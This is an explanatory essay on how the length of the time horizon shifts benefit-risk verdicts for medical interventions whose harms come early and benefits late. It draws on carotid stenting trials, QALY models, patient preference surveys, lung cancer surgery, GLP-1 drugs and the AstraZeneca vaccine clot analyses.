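# How the chosen time horizon changes benefit-risk verdicts for interventions with rare severe harms

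## How a benefit-risk analysis weighs rare severe harms

Benefit-risk analysis compares an intervention's benefits with its harms to judge whether people are better off with it than without it. Regulators use it for drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and the same reasoning applies to other technologies that help many people and severely injure a few. Every such analysis counts outcomes over a period called its time horizon. Benefits and harms seldom occur at the same time, so the length of that period can determine the verdict.

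A recent trial in stroke prevention is an example. Severe narrowing of the carotid artery, which carries blood through the neck to the brain, raises the risk of a stroke. A doctor can widen the artery with a stent (a small mesh tube), but the procedure occasionally causes a stroke. Brott, Howard and Meschia (2025) randomly assigned 1,245 patients without recent symptoms to intensive medical treatment, either alone or with a stent. In the first 44 days, 8 of the 616 patients in the stenting group had a stroke or died (1.3%), against none of the 629 in the medical group. After that, strokes on the side of the narrowed artery occurred at a rate of 0.4% a year in the stenting group and 1.7% a year in the medical group. At four years, the totals were 2.8% in the stenting group and 6.0% in the medical group.

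An analyst would reject stenting over a six-week horizon but recommend it over four years. Stenting starts with a loss of 1.3 percentage points, then gains about 1.3 points a year, so it breaks even roughly a year after day 44.

### Comparator, risk and hazard

The comparator is what would happen without the intervention. In the stenting trial, it was intensive medical care, with targets for blood pressure and cholesterol and health coaching by telephone. These details matter because comparators change over time. Randomized trials from the 1990s and early 2000s had found that endarterectomy, an operation to clear the artery, prevented strokes better than the medicine of the day. When Brott and colleagues tested the operation against modern medicine in a parallel trial, the four-year figures were 3.7% with surgery and 5.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the stenting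 trial, 17% of the comparator group eventually had a stent or an operation, so the trial compared immediate stenting with medical treatment first and a later procedure for some.

Absolute risk is the chance that an outcome happens to a person within a stated time. The absolute risk difference at four years was 3.2 percentage points in favor of stenting, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.9. Relative risk is one risk divided by the other, and here the medical group's risk was 2.13 times that of the stenting group. For rare harms, relative risk alone can mislead. A drug that doubles a risk of one in a million harms far fewer people than one that doubles a risk of 3%, though both have a relative risk of 2.

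A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Medical papers often report a hazard ratio, one group's hazard divided by the other's, as a single number for the whole study. This is reliable only if the ratio stays constant, which it does not when harm comes early and benefit late. *Long-term clinical outcomes of bariatric surgery in adults with severe obesity*, which drew on records of 304,157 people, reported an adjusted hazard ratio for death after weight-loss surgery of 1.91 in the first 90 days, 0.58 over the first five years and 0.95 thereafter. The data for the first 90 days and for the period after year five are also compatible with no difference. The single ratio for the entire follow-up, 0.76, does not show these changes. *Standardised survival probabilities*, a methods paper, recommends absolute differences at fixed times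 as more informative, and they are nearly essential for comparing time horizons.

Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once within a stated time. Suppose the hazard is constant at λ per year and the time is T years. Cut T into n short intervals. The chance of escaping the event in any one interval is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance of escaping it in all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals shrink. The cumulative risk is therefore

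1 − e^(−λT).

The medical group had 28 strokes in 1,686 person-years after day 44, a hazard of 0.0166 a year. For the remaining 3.88 years of the four-year period, the formula gives a cumulative risk of 6.2%, close to the 6.0% that the investigators estimated directly. When λT is small, the cumulative risk is nearly equal to λT, so a harm with a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year has a ten-year risk of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The formula needs adjusting when people may die of something else first, which is called a competing risk. Brott and colleagues ran a supporting analysis to allow for this.

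With these quantities the verdict becomes a sum. The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by its severity. Net benefit is benefits minus harms on a common scale, relative to the comparator:

net benefit(T) = Σ wᵢ × [Rᵢ(comparator, T) − Rᵢ(intervention, T)]

Here Rᵢ is the cumulative risk of bad outcome i up to the horizon T, and wᵢ is its severity. Outcomes the intervention prevents count as positive terms, and outcomes it causes count as negative ones. A rare severe outcome can outweigh a common mild one because a large w multiplies a small difference in R. In practice, most disagreements are about the weights.

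### Putting a grave harm and a modest benefit on one scale

The simplest method counts events of the same kind on both sides, such as deaths prevented and deaths caused, without weighting them. In *Quantitative benefit-risk analysis for prophylactic vaccines*, Yang, Yogurtcu and colleagues (2026) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommend starting with the simplest adequate approach. They point out that such counts are transparent and avoid the false precision of complicated models. But events of the same kind can differ in severity. In the FDA's analysis of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, hospital stays for COVID-19 were usually longer and more intensive than stays for the inflammation, which were often for monitoring only. The usual summaries of counts, such as the ratio of events prevented to events caused or the difference between them, have the same problem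 because, as Yang and colleagues note, they treat a prevented event and a caused event as equally important.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) account for severity by weighting each year of life for its quality, commonly with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than death. Researchers get the weights from surveys such as time trade-off interviews, in which they ask how many years in full health a person would consider as good as ten years with a given disability. An answer of seven implies a weight of 0.7. The analyst then adds up the weighted years under the intervention and under the comparator, and favours whichever has the higher total. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to calculate these totals. A decision tree lists every path a patient might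 take, with its probability, and suits short horizons. A Markov model moves a simulated population between states such as healthy, ill and dead in repeated cycles, and suits long horizons and events that recur.

Multi-criteria decision analysis is broader. The analyst lists the criteria, measures each option on each one, converts the measurements to a common scale, weights the criteria and adds up the weighted scores. The method appeared in 62.7% of the 83 documents in a review that Suzumura and colleagues cite, compared with 21.7% for Markov models. Yang and colleagues describe an application to whooping-cough vaccines in which clinical and epidemiological experts set the weights by "swing weighting", judging how much it would matter to move each criterion from its worst level to its best. The older whole-cell vaccine, which causes more side effects but seems to protect for longer, generally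 scored higher than the newer acellular type, though the ranges of likely scores overlapped a good deal. Any such result may depend on who sets the weights, since parents might not have agreed with the experts.

The stenting trial shows how much these methods can differ. Per 1,000 patients, there were 60 events over four years with medical treatment and 28 with stenting, of which about 13 came in the first 44 days and 15 later. Stenting therefore caused 13 early events and prevented about 45 later ones. The events also differed in severity. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, the stenting group's actual count of eight early events comprised one death, two disabling strokes and five nondisabling strokes, while the medical group's excess at four years consisted of nondisabling strokes.

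Suppose that all 45 prevented strokes were nondisabling. Suppose also, for illustration, that a patient's life before any stroke has a quality weight of 0.8, and that a nondisabling stroke lowers this weight by 0.1, a disabling stroke by 0.4 and death by the full 0.8. If we ignore duration, the same judgments of severity give a simple weighted score of 1 point for a nondisabling stroke, 4 for a disabling stroke and 8 for a death.

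| Scale (per 1,000 patients, four years) | Caused early | Prevented later | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 13 | 45 | +32 events |
| Weighted score | 34 | 45 | +11 points |
| QALYs | 13.6 | 9.0 | −4.6 QALYs |

Counting events makes stenting look clearly worthwhile. Weighting them by severity removes two-thirds of the advantage, and calculating QALYs reverses the verdict. The weighted score and the QALY calculation assume the same severity for each outcome, but they differ because of timing. A patient who has a stroke in the first weeks lives with it for nearly the full four years, whereas each stroke prevented during that period saves, on average, only about two years of disability before the analysis ends. If stenting kept preventing strokes at the same rate, the QALY balance would turn positive at about six years, compared with just over one year for the event count.

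The QALY result is sensitive to its inputs, though. Doubling the loss from a nondisabling stroke to 0.2 turns the deficit into a gain of about 1 QALY. If the prevented strokes included as many disabling ones as the procedure caused, the deficit would shrink to just under 3. More than a third of the loss comes from a single death among 616 patients, so the true death rate could easily be half or double what the trial recorded. Outcomes may also be worse in ordinary practice because, as NEJM Clinician notes, the doctors who placed the stents first had to demonstrate low complication rates. If the early risk were twice as high, it would take about twice as long for even the count of events to favor stenting.

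### Asking people what risk they would accept

Another approach is to ask people how much risk they would take. Their maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of a given harm that they would accept in exchange for a given benefit. Researchers usually measure it with a discrete-choice experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two imaginary treatments that differ in several features. They then use a statistical model to estimate from these choices how much each feature matters to respondents, and calculate the maximum acceptable risk as the added risk that exactly cancels the appeal of the benefit.

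Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, did this with 176 patients who had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The timing resembled that of stenting, because CAR-T, a treatment with engineered immune cells, is dangerous in the first few months and may then give a long period without relapse or further treatment. About 65% of the respondents were willing to trade risk for benefit. For two more relapse-free years, they would have accepted up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment within three months if there was no risk of a severe hospitalization, or a 30% risk of such a hospitalization if there was no risk of death. Another 28% would accept no increase in the risk of death for any benefit on offer, and the remaining 7% gave uninformative answers.

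These percentages deserve some caution. Only 17% of invited patients opened the survey, and the 30% figure exceeds the highest hospitalization risk that respondents saw, which was 20%. The share of refusers also depends on the model. In an earlier version with two unrestricted groups, 53% of respondents fell into the group that cared only about the risk of death. Sutphin and colleagues add that some people may have picked the lower risk to avoid the effort of comparing. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, raise a more general problem. Conventional estimates vary one risk while holding the others fixed, but a patient has to accept all the risks of a treatment together. Someone who would take an 8% risk of death alone, or a 30% risk of hospitalization alone, would not necessarily accept both. Fairchild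 and colleagues propose reporting the combinations of risks that people would accept jointly.

Regulators use patient preference surveys. In the training talk for the FDA's guidance for medical device makers, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, the health economist David Gebben recalls that a preference study published in 2015 was part of the assessment behind the approval of an obesity device.

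### The FDA's framework

For new drugs and vaccines the agency works mainly in words. The law requires that a drug be safe and effective, and since every drug can do harm, the FDA interprets "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out a table with four rows:

- **Analysis of condition:** how serious the disease is, how it progresses and whom it affects.
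- **Current treatment options:** what else patients can use, and how well it works.
- **Benefit:** the size, durability and clinical importance of the effect, and how strong the evidence for it is.
- **Risk and risk management:** the severity, frequency and reversibility of harms, and whether warnings, monitoring or restrictions on use could reduce them.

For each row, the reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. An overall judgment follows. The first two rows serve much of the purpose of a comparator, because a risk that is tolerable for an untreatable cancer may be intolerable for a mild complaint with several good remedies. No row covers the time horizon, but the agency lists the time course of benefits and risks among the considerations for the overall judgment. Its example is a treatment whose adverse events come soon after it starts and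 whose benefits take years to build up.

The FDA may still approve a drug with a serious risk if it can identify a group of patients for whom the balance of benefit and risk is better, or if a lower dose keeps most of the benefit. It also considers whether patients can tell early on that the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can then stop taking it and avoid further exposure. Patients don't have that option with a one-time procedure such as stent placement.

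The agency considers the descriptive approach adequate "in many cases". It considers further quantitative analysis useful when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainties significant, and it advises companies that expect a serious risk to plan that analysis early, partly to reduce the temptation to choose a method after seeing the results. Yang and colleagues describe reviewers deciding without it when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse. If the balance is close or uncertain, reviewers add quantitative analysis if adequate data and a sound method exist, and otherwise rely on judgment. The calculation never determines the decision, and it cannot make up for a poorly designed trial.

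Tervonen, Veldwijk and Payne (2023), in *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment in Medical Product Decision Making*, reserve "quantitative benefit-risk assessment" for analyses with explicit weights on the outcomes, whereas the FDA staff also apply the term to side-by-side counts. As the stenting figures suggest, a count without explicit weights still weights the outcomes implicitly, because it treats a death and a minor stroke as equal.

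### Whether rare severe harms deserve extra weight

All the methods so far multiply probability by severity and add the results. Many people feel that this gives too little weight to a rare catastrophe, for several reasons.

Risk aversion is one reason to give a rare severe harm more weight than its expected value. An average describes what happens over many repetitions, but a patient has the operation once and may reasonably care about the worst case more than its probability alone would warrant. The myeloma patients who refused any added risk of death may be an example. Defenders of expected value reply that the severity weights already include much of this aversion. If a patient expects ten more good years and values a relapse-free year at 0.4 of a year more than a year in relapse, two extra relapse-free years are worth 0.8 of a year to them. An 8% chance of losing ten years is an expected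 loss of 0.8 of a year. Expected value would therefore recommend a maximum acceptable risk of roughly 8%, and an extra penalty for risk would count the same aversion twice. This argument is harder to apply to the patients who refused any added risk, unless they were using a mental shortcut.

The case for relying on averages is even stronger for a public body. If 100,000 people have a procedure with a 1.3% risk of harm, close to 1,300 of them will be harmed, so choosing an option with a worse average means more people are injured. This holds only if the harms occur independently. A contaminated batch or a shared design fault can injure many people at once, and the total can then differ greatly from the average even in a large population.

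Another objection distinguishes causing harm from allowing it. The doctor causes a stroke that occurs during stenting, while the disease causes one that occurs under medical treatment. In ordinary morality and much of medical ethics, causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. Defenders of expected value reply that the patient has equal reason to fear both strokes, and that anyone who did not know which group of victims they would belong to would choose the option with fewer strokes in total.

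In the stenting example, an analysis can reflect this moral difference by multiplying every harm the procedure causes by some factor. Judged by the count of events, stenting remains the better option until the factor reaches about 3.5. On the weighted score, the limit is about 1.3, so even a mild version of the objection would change the recommendation. The objection is weakest when one person faces both the risk and the benefit and has agreed to the exchange. It is much stronger when the people harmed are not the people helped, or when they did not consent.

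The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk of serious harm in a preventive medicine because the people who take it may be healthy, and Yang and colleagues make the same point about vaccines. An expected-value analysis explains at least part of this lower tolerance. A healthy person has a low chance of getting the disease, so they have little to gain and often many good years to lose, and the product must be very safe to be worth taking. The agency does not quantify its lower tolerance, so it is unclear whether it is stricter than such an analysis would require. The analysis can also include the damage to public trust when a healthy volunteer is injured, weighted by its probability and severity, though one might cite that damage as a reason to be stricter.

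On balance, the case for always giving rare severe harms extra weight seems weak, because much of its appeal comes from facts that a careful analysis would count anyway. The case is stronger in particular circumstances, especially where harms are correlated or fall on people who did not consent. An analyst who wants to add extra weight should state it explicitly, so that others can see how large it must be to change the verdict.

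### Time horizon, observation window and risk window

Almost every analysis of this kind involves three easily confused lengths of time. The time horizon, or outcome window, is the period over which the analysis counts benefits and harms. In the stenting trial it was four years. The observation window is the time, or the number of uses, over which researchers have observed outcomes. Brott and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 3.6 years, and the last to enroll for only one year, so the four-year estimates rest partly on the patients who joined early. The risk window is the period after an exposure during which the analysis attributes a harm to it. In this trial, any stroke or death within 44 days counted against the assigned treatment; after that, only a stroke caused by a blockage on the side of the narrowed artery did.

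A risk window that is too short misses delayed injuries, and one that is too long counts unrelated events as harms of the treatment. A time horizon can extend past the observation window only if analysts make assumptions about what happens afterward. *Joint Assessment of Intended and Unintended Effects of Medications*, a study of drugs for an eye disease that destroys central vision, subtracted the QALYs lost to side effects from the QALYs gained in eyesight over ten years. The analysts had to assume what would happen to the benefit after the first 12 months of treatment, and in one scenario they assumed that patients kept gaining or losing vision at the rate seen in the trial.

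AI benchmarking uses "time horizon" in an unrelated sense, to mean the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

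## How net benefit changes as the horizon lengthens

In the stenting trial the verdict changed once, about a year after the early strokes. With other interventions it never changes, or changes from good to bad, or changes more than once. The timing of the benefits and harms determines which of these happens, so it helps to write net benefit as a function of the horizon T:

net benefit(T) = Σ [b(t) − w × h(t)] − K, summed over the years t = 1 to T

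Here b(t) is the benefit rate, the good the intervention does in year t relative to the comparator. The harm rate h(t) is the number of extra harms in that year, and w is the severity of one harm in the same units as the benefit. K is the harm at the start, such as deaths during an operation, already multiplied by its severity. This is the earlier net benefit formula with the risk differences split by year. All rates are per person who started the intervention, because a terminal harm such as death also ends that person's later benefits. This loss matters more when exposure continues.

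Net benefit can be plotted as a curve against the horizon T. The curve's height at T is the total net benefit up to that point, and its slope in any year is that year's benefit minus its weighted harm. A patient deciding whether to start needs the height at the chosen horizon. A patient who has already started and could stop needs only the slope from now on, because an operative risk they have survived no longer affects the decision. The break-even time is the horizon at which the curve crosses zero.

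### Three timing patterns

Suppose an intervention has no upfront benefit or harm, and its benefit and harm rates are constant. Net benefit is then (b − wh) × T, which has the same sign for every T. A longer horizon therefore increases the size of the net benefit or net harm but doesn't change the verdict.

Now suppose that the harm comes first, as a loss of K, and the intervention then yields a constant net gain of g a year. Net benefit over a horizon of T years is gT − K, so an analyst would accept the intervention only if the horizon is longer than the break-even time, K/g. Because g is in the denominator, the break-even time is very uncertain when the yearly gain is small. In the stenting trial, even if the early loss was exactly 1.3 points, the confidence interval for the four-year difference is compatible with break-even times from about eight months to two years eight months after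 day 44. If the yearly gain fades before it has added up to K, the intervention never breaks even.

When the harm comes late, a short horizon overstates net benefit instead. Suppose an intervention yields 2 points of benefit a year from the start and causes 3 points of harm a year from the end of year 5 onward. Net benefit climbs to 10 points at year 5, then falls by 1 point a year and reaches zero at year 15. In general, if the harm begins after L years and its weighted rate wh exceeds b, the break-even time is L × wh/(wh − b). An analyst with a ten-year horizon would find a net benefit of 5 points and approve, although the intervention would have been doing more harm than good for five years. If stopping it also stops the harm, the best policy is to use it for five years, which neither "accept" nor "reject" describes well.

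A curve can also cross zero more than once. For example, an implant might cause a loss of 2 points at the operation, add 1 point a year for ten years, then wear out and subtract 1 point a year. It would break even at year 2, peak at 8 points in year 10, and fall below zero after year 18. An analysis would therefore favor the implant at five years, but not at one or twenty-five. The number of crossings is limited because the curve must change direction between them, and it does so only when the yearly balance of benefit and harm changes sign. If early harm gives way to lasting benefit, the curve can cross zero at most once.

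### Deaths and life-years break even at different times

Even with the timing settled, the break-even time depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose an operation kills 2% of patients at once and then lowers the yearly risk of death by 0.5 percentage points. If p is the operative risk and δ is the yearly reduction, the difference in survival after t years is about δt − p, as long as the risks are small. The two survival curves cross when this difference is zero, at t = p/δ = 0.02/0.005 = 4 years.

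Life-years are the area under a survival curve, so the operation changes life-years up to a horizon T by the integral of δt − p from 0 to T, which is δT²/2 − pT. This change is zero at T = 2p/δ, or 8 years.

| Horizon | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Life-years gained per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −10 | −30 |
| 4 years | 0 | −40 |
| 6 years | 10 | −30 |
| 8 years | 20 | 0 |
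| 10 years | 30 | 50 |

The loss of life-years is greatest at year 4, when the numbers of survivors are equal. By then, the patients who died in the operation have lost four years each, while those it saved have had little time to benefit. With a horizon between 4 and 8 years, counting deaths favors the operation but counting life-years does not. Life-years up to a horizon, averaged over all patients, are called the restricted mean survival time. In the stenting example, the gap between events and QALYs was wider than a factor of two because the early events were also more severe.

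The small-risk formulas ignore deaths from other causes, which limit how long patients can benefit. If the yearly death rate is 3% without the operation and 2.5% with it, life-years break even at about 8.4 years instead of 8. With rates of 10% and 9.5%, they break even at about 9.5 years. If the rate without the operation is above 25%, the same 0.5-point reduction is never enough for life-years to break even, however long the horizon, although the survival curves still cross at about year 4. The operation lengthens life on average only if it cuts the yearly death rate by a larger proportion than the operative risk, and 0.5 points off a rate of 25% is a 2% cut, which only equals that risk.

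Another problem with counting survivors at long horizons is that everyone eventually dies, so the difference between treatments shrinks to zero. *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians* (2026) gives an example from patients aged 90 and over with early lung cancer. Survival was 4 percentage points higher with surgery than with radiation after one year, 18 points after three, 15 after five and 9 after ten. Surgery's advantage at year 10 was half that at year 3, but it was still adding life-years because its survival curve remained higher. The patients were not randomly assigned, and doctors probably operated on the fitter ones, so some of the difference may not be due to surgery.

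If one treatment's survival curve is above the other's at every point, the verdict is the same whether we count deaths or life-years, and whatever the horizon. Economists call this stochastic dominance. *Probabilities and preferences* (Sommers and Zeckhauser, 2008) defines the dominant treatment as the one that offers at least as high a chance of reaching each outcome or a better one, and a higher chance for some outcomes. Anyone who ranks the outcomes in the same order should choose it. If the curves cross, neither treatment dominates, and the choice depends on how a patient values early and late years.

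### Five-year survival and lung cancer

*Fallacy of the five year survival in lung cancer* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1978) examined the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for patients with operable lung cancer. According to O'Brien's *What Are My Chances Doctor?* (1986), at best, 33% of patients were alive five years after surgery, compared with 21% after radiotherapy. But about 10% died from the operation, and survival was higher with radiotherapy until the curves crossed at around two years.

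A patient who heard only the five-year figures would presumably choose surgery, but its advantage is smaller when measured in life-years. If the difference in survival changed linearly from −10 points at the start to zero at year 2, and then to +12 at year 5, surgery would break even in life-years a little after year 4. By year 5 it would have added about one month of life per patient. Most of its benefit would come after that, among the extra survivors.

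McNeil and colleagues then asked how much patients valued those later years. In interviews, patients chose between a certain period of survival and a gamble with a 50% chance of a longer life and a 50% chance of immediate death. The certain period that a patient considers exactly as good as the gamble is its certainty equivalent. O'Brien gives the example of a 50-50 gamble between 50 years and immediate death, which averages 25 years. A cautious person might be equally happy with a certain 15 years. For that person, the first 15 years are worth as much as the next 35, so an early year counts on average about 2.3 times as much as a later one. This reduces the weight of the later years, much as shortening the horizon would.

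McNeil and colleagues used these answers to draw a curve for each patient showing how much the patient valued different lengths of life, then combined it with the survival data for both treatments. The researchers found that the patients were quite averse to any risk of immediate death, and that radiotherapy was the better treatment for several of them despite its lower five-year survival.

A patient may have good reasons to value the next few years more than later ones. Sommers and Zeckhauser mention someone who will not consider a treatment with a significant short-term risk of death because their daughter is getting married next year. They distinguish this impatience from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure outcome even over a gamble with a better average. The interviews could not fully separate the two preferences, because the bad outcome in the gamble was both uncertain and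 immediate.

The interview method may also have exaggerated the patients' caution. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, suspected that a 50% chance of dying in a week would have produced less risk-averse answers than a 50% chance of dying immediately. They added that a patient with a moral rule against suicide might refuse the gamble for that reason alone, and that fear soon after a diagnosis could make answers more or less risk-averse. In a later study of cancer of the larynx, the same team replaced immediate death with death in a few months.

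The way doctors describe outcomes also affects which treatment people prefer. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave different groups of respondents the same kind of choice between surgery and radiation. Respondents found surgery substantially more attractive when the outcomes were given as life expectancy rather than cumulative probabilities. Life expectancy averages the operative deaths into a whole lifetime, whereas cumulative probabilities can show them separately. Surgery was also more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying, although the outcomes were the same. Such answers are therefore weak evidence of a fixed preference about time.

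A newer choice experiment, *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies* (2023), is evidence against the 1978 result but does not refute it. Patients gave the most weight to the chance of being alive after five years, and over half always picked the option with the highest chance of survival. However, the experiment presented survival at a single horizon, so patients could not show how they would trade survival in year 1 against survival in year 6, and some may have always chosen the highest survival figure as a shortcut.

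The operation has also become much safer. Pharmacy Times reports on 76,623 patients who had surgery for early-stage lung cancer and 8,216 who had targeted radiation. Within 30 days, 2.1% of the surgery group and 0.7% of the radiation group had died. The extra early risk from surgery was about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 10 in the 1978 figures. The crossing time is proportional to that risk, so it would fall from two years to three or four months if surgery's yearly advantage were unchanged. But radiation has improved too, so that advantage may have changed. Among patients aged 80 and over, 3.9% died within 30 days of surgery and 0.9% within 30 days of radiation, so the extra early risk was about twice as large for people with fewer years left to benefit from surgery.

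For an individual, remaining life expectancy sets the longest horizon that can matter. Doubilet and McNeil (1982) estimated how surgery for stomach cancer with no known spread affects life expectancy. They did this indirectly, because withholding the operation for comparison would have been unethical. In their estimate, surgery raised life expectancy for average men and women up to age 80 and made no difference at 90. They concluded that it suited patients who were neutral about risk or liked it, which leaves the choice open for cautious patients even at younger ages.

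### Procedural deaths and one-time costs in economic models

The same pattern appears in health economists' simulations of two hypothetical therapies. The new therapy had a lower long-term death rate, but its procedure killed some patients and it cost more at the start. Over short horizons, it was worse on both cost and survival. It produced a net gain in life only when the horizon was long enough for the later benefit to outweigh the procedural deaths. Discounting later outcomes made the choice of horizon matter less.

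When a therapy is more effective but also more expensive, economists report its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost divided by the extra health gained. A one-time cost acts like an early harm because it is incurred in full at the start, while the health gains build up over time. Sander and Krahn (2007), in *Time Horizon Bias in Economic Evaluations*, ran a Markov model of two hypothetical strategies over horizons from 5 to 50 years, assuming that trial data covered the first five. With a one-time cost and fairly optimistic assumptions about survival after the trial, moving from a 5-year to a 10-year horizon cut the ratio by more than 60%. Extending the horizon beyond 15 years usually changed it by less than 20%.

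The first drop is about as large as the surgery example would suggest. If a survival advantage widens steadily from zero, life-years gained grow with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon would cut the cost per life-year by 75%. If the advantage appears at once and stays the same, the reduction would be 50%. But the second five years in this model are extrapolated, so much of the improvement depends on survival assumptions that no trial had tested.

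A longer horizon can make a new treatment look better or worse. *Effect of time horizon on incremental cost-effectiveness ratios* (Sondhi, 2005) compared cases in which the cumulative health difference between two treatments grew, stayed constant or shrank over time. With a longer horizon, the cost-effectiveness ratio fell when the difference grew and rose when it shrank, regardless of how costs changed. Sondhi concluded that every cost-effectiveness analysis should test alternative horizons.

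### Weight-loss drugs and falling harm rates

Some harms are most common early in treatment and then fade. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite, often cause nausea and vomiting at first, but these tend to fade as patients get used to the drug. In *GLP-1 receptor agonists for weight reduction in people living with obesity*, Moll, Frey and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for net benefit. They combined eight randomized trials with 8,847 participants and compared the drugs with placebo over one and two years. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise.

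The researchers had no survey of what such patients care about, so they assigned the weights themselves, on a scale where death would count as 1. Losing at least 10% of body weight counted 0.25 and losing at least 5% counted 0.1. Nausea and other digestive complaints counted 0.05 each, while gallstones, hair loss and pancreatitis counted 0.25 each. The researchers then ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty, and recorded how often the benefit exceeded the harm. They called a treatment beneficial only if this happened in at least 60% of the runs.

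| Probability of net benefit | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weight loss, constant harm rates | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10% weight loss, falling harm rates | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5% weight loss, constant harm rates | 0.13 | 0.01 |

For a 10% weight loss, the verdict became less clear as the horizon lengthened, even though the rates were constant, because the model counts only each person's first occurrence of an event. The drugs raised the yearly rate of reaching the target from 98 to about 403 per 1,000 people. By the formula for cumulative risk, that means about 238 extra successes per 1,000 in the first year but only 137 in the second, since many people have already succeeded. First cases of the rarer harms decline more slowly. With the researchers' weights, the benefit adds about 60 points in the first year and 34 in the second, while the harms subtract about 36 and 31. Nearly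 all the net benefit therefore comes in the first year, and a third year on the same assumptions would be a net loss.

That result comes more from the model than from the drugs, because the model counts no further benefit when a person keeps the weight off for a second year but still counts another person's first bout of nausea in that year as a harm.

In the alternative analysis, Moll and colleagues kept the rates of common side effects constant for three months, lowered them by 10%, 40% and 50% over the next three quarters, and then held them steady. Several of the trials had recorded such a decline. This change favoured the treatment more at two years than at one, because the lower rates apply to the whole of the second year. An analyst who assumes that early harm rates persist will therefore tend to underrate a treatment whose side effects become less common, and the error grows with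 the horizon. The 5% target still failed at both horizons, so the size of the benefit mattered more in this case than the timing of the harm.

The rare severe harms hardly affected these results. The estimate for pancreatitis was 4 extra cases per 1,000 people over two years, a harm worth 1 point compared with a net benefit of about 26. But the confidence interval ran from 2 fewer cases to 39 more, and at the upper end pancreatitis alone would remove about a third of the net benefit. The trials lasted between one and two years, too short to reveal slow harms or most of the long-term benefit. Moll and colleagues cite a trial in which semaglutide reduced repeat cardiovascular events by 20%, but their calculation leaves out this benefit. They also note that weight stabilizes after the first year or two and returns when patients stop the drug, so patients who continue are exposed to more harm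 without losing more weight. They left the balance of benefits and harms in long-term use to a separate analysis.

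## Immediate harm and gradual benefit: vaccines

When a vaccine causes a rare severe reaction, it usually does so within days or weeks of the dose. The benefit takes longer, because a vaccine prevents illness only when a vaccinated person encounters the infection. Net benefit therefore starts with a loss K and then rises by g a month, as it did with stenting, except that g now depends on how much infection is circulating. If i is the monthly chance of infection without the vaccine, s is the chance that an infection becomes severe, and e is the vaccine's effectiveness against severe disease, then g = i × s × e, and the break-even time is

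K / (i × s × e).

A hypothetical vaccine causes 20 severe reactions per million doses. In a quiet period it prevents 2 equally severe cases of disease per million people each month, so it breaks even after 10 months. In an epidemic it prevents 20 a month and breaks even after one month. An analyst who counts four months of benefit would find a net loss of 12 severe cases per million in the quiet period and a net gain of 60 in the epidemic.

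The calculation counts harms only for a short time after vaccination. *Benefit Risk contextualisation of COVID-19 vaccines in the EU* (Abrams, Crèvecoeur and colleagues, 2022), a report to the European Union's drug regulator, used a risk window of 30 days for blood clots and 14 days for heart inflammation. Extending the horizon past these windows adds only benefit, unless the vaccine also does harm years later, as one dengue vaccine did.

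### The AstraZeneca vaccine and blood clots

Regulators faced this trade-off in 2021 with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. A few recipients developed thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), in which blood clots form while the blood is low in platelets, the cells that help it clot. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) estimated the risk at about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people.

The best-known comparison was *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that specializes in explaining risk. It compared TTS cases with the intensive care (ICU) admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, because the group wanted a benefit about as serious as the harm. It assumed 80% effectiveness and used three infection levels that Britain had recently experienced. Even at the lowest level, the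 vaccine would prevent 14.1 admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, compared with 0.2 clots. For people in their twenties, the figures at that level were 0.8 admissions prevented and 1.1 clots.

The Australian Government's *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm from COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) adapted the British method. For the youngest adults in each analysis, dividing the number of clots by the number of admissions prevented per week gives the break-even time in weeks.

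| Youngest adults, per 100,000 vaccinated | Infections per 100,000 in 16 weeks | Clots caused | ICU admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (20–29), low | 2,240 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 22 weeks |
| Britain, medium | 6,720 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8 weeks |
| Britain, high | 22,400 | 1.1 | 6.9 | under 3 weeks |
| Australia (18–29), low | 29 | 1.9 | 0.1 | about 6 years |
| Australia, medium | 275 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 23 weeks |
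| Australia, high | 3,544 | 1.9 | 6 | 5 weeks |

If the window were six months instead of 16 weeks, the British low-infection figures would be 1.3 admissions prevented against 1.1 clots, and the verdict for people in their twenties would reverse. In Australia's low scenario, the window would have had to be about six years, which is unrealistically long. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a rounded figure of 0.1, and the true value could be anywhere from about four to twelve years.

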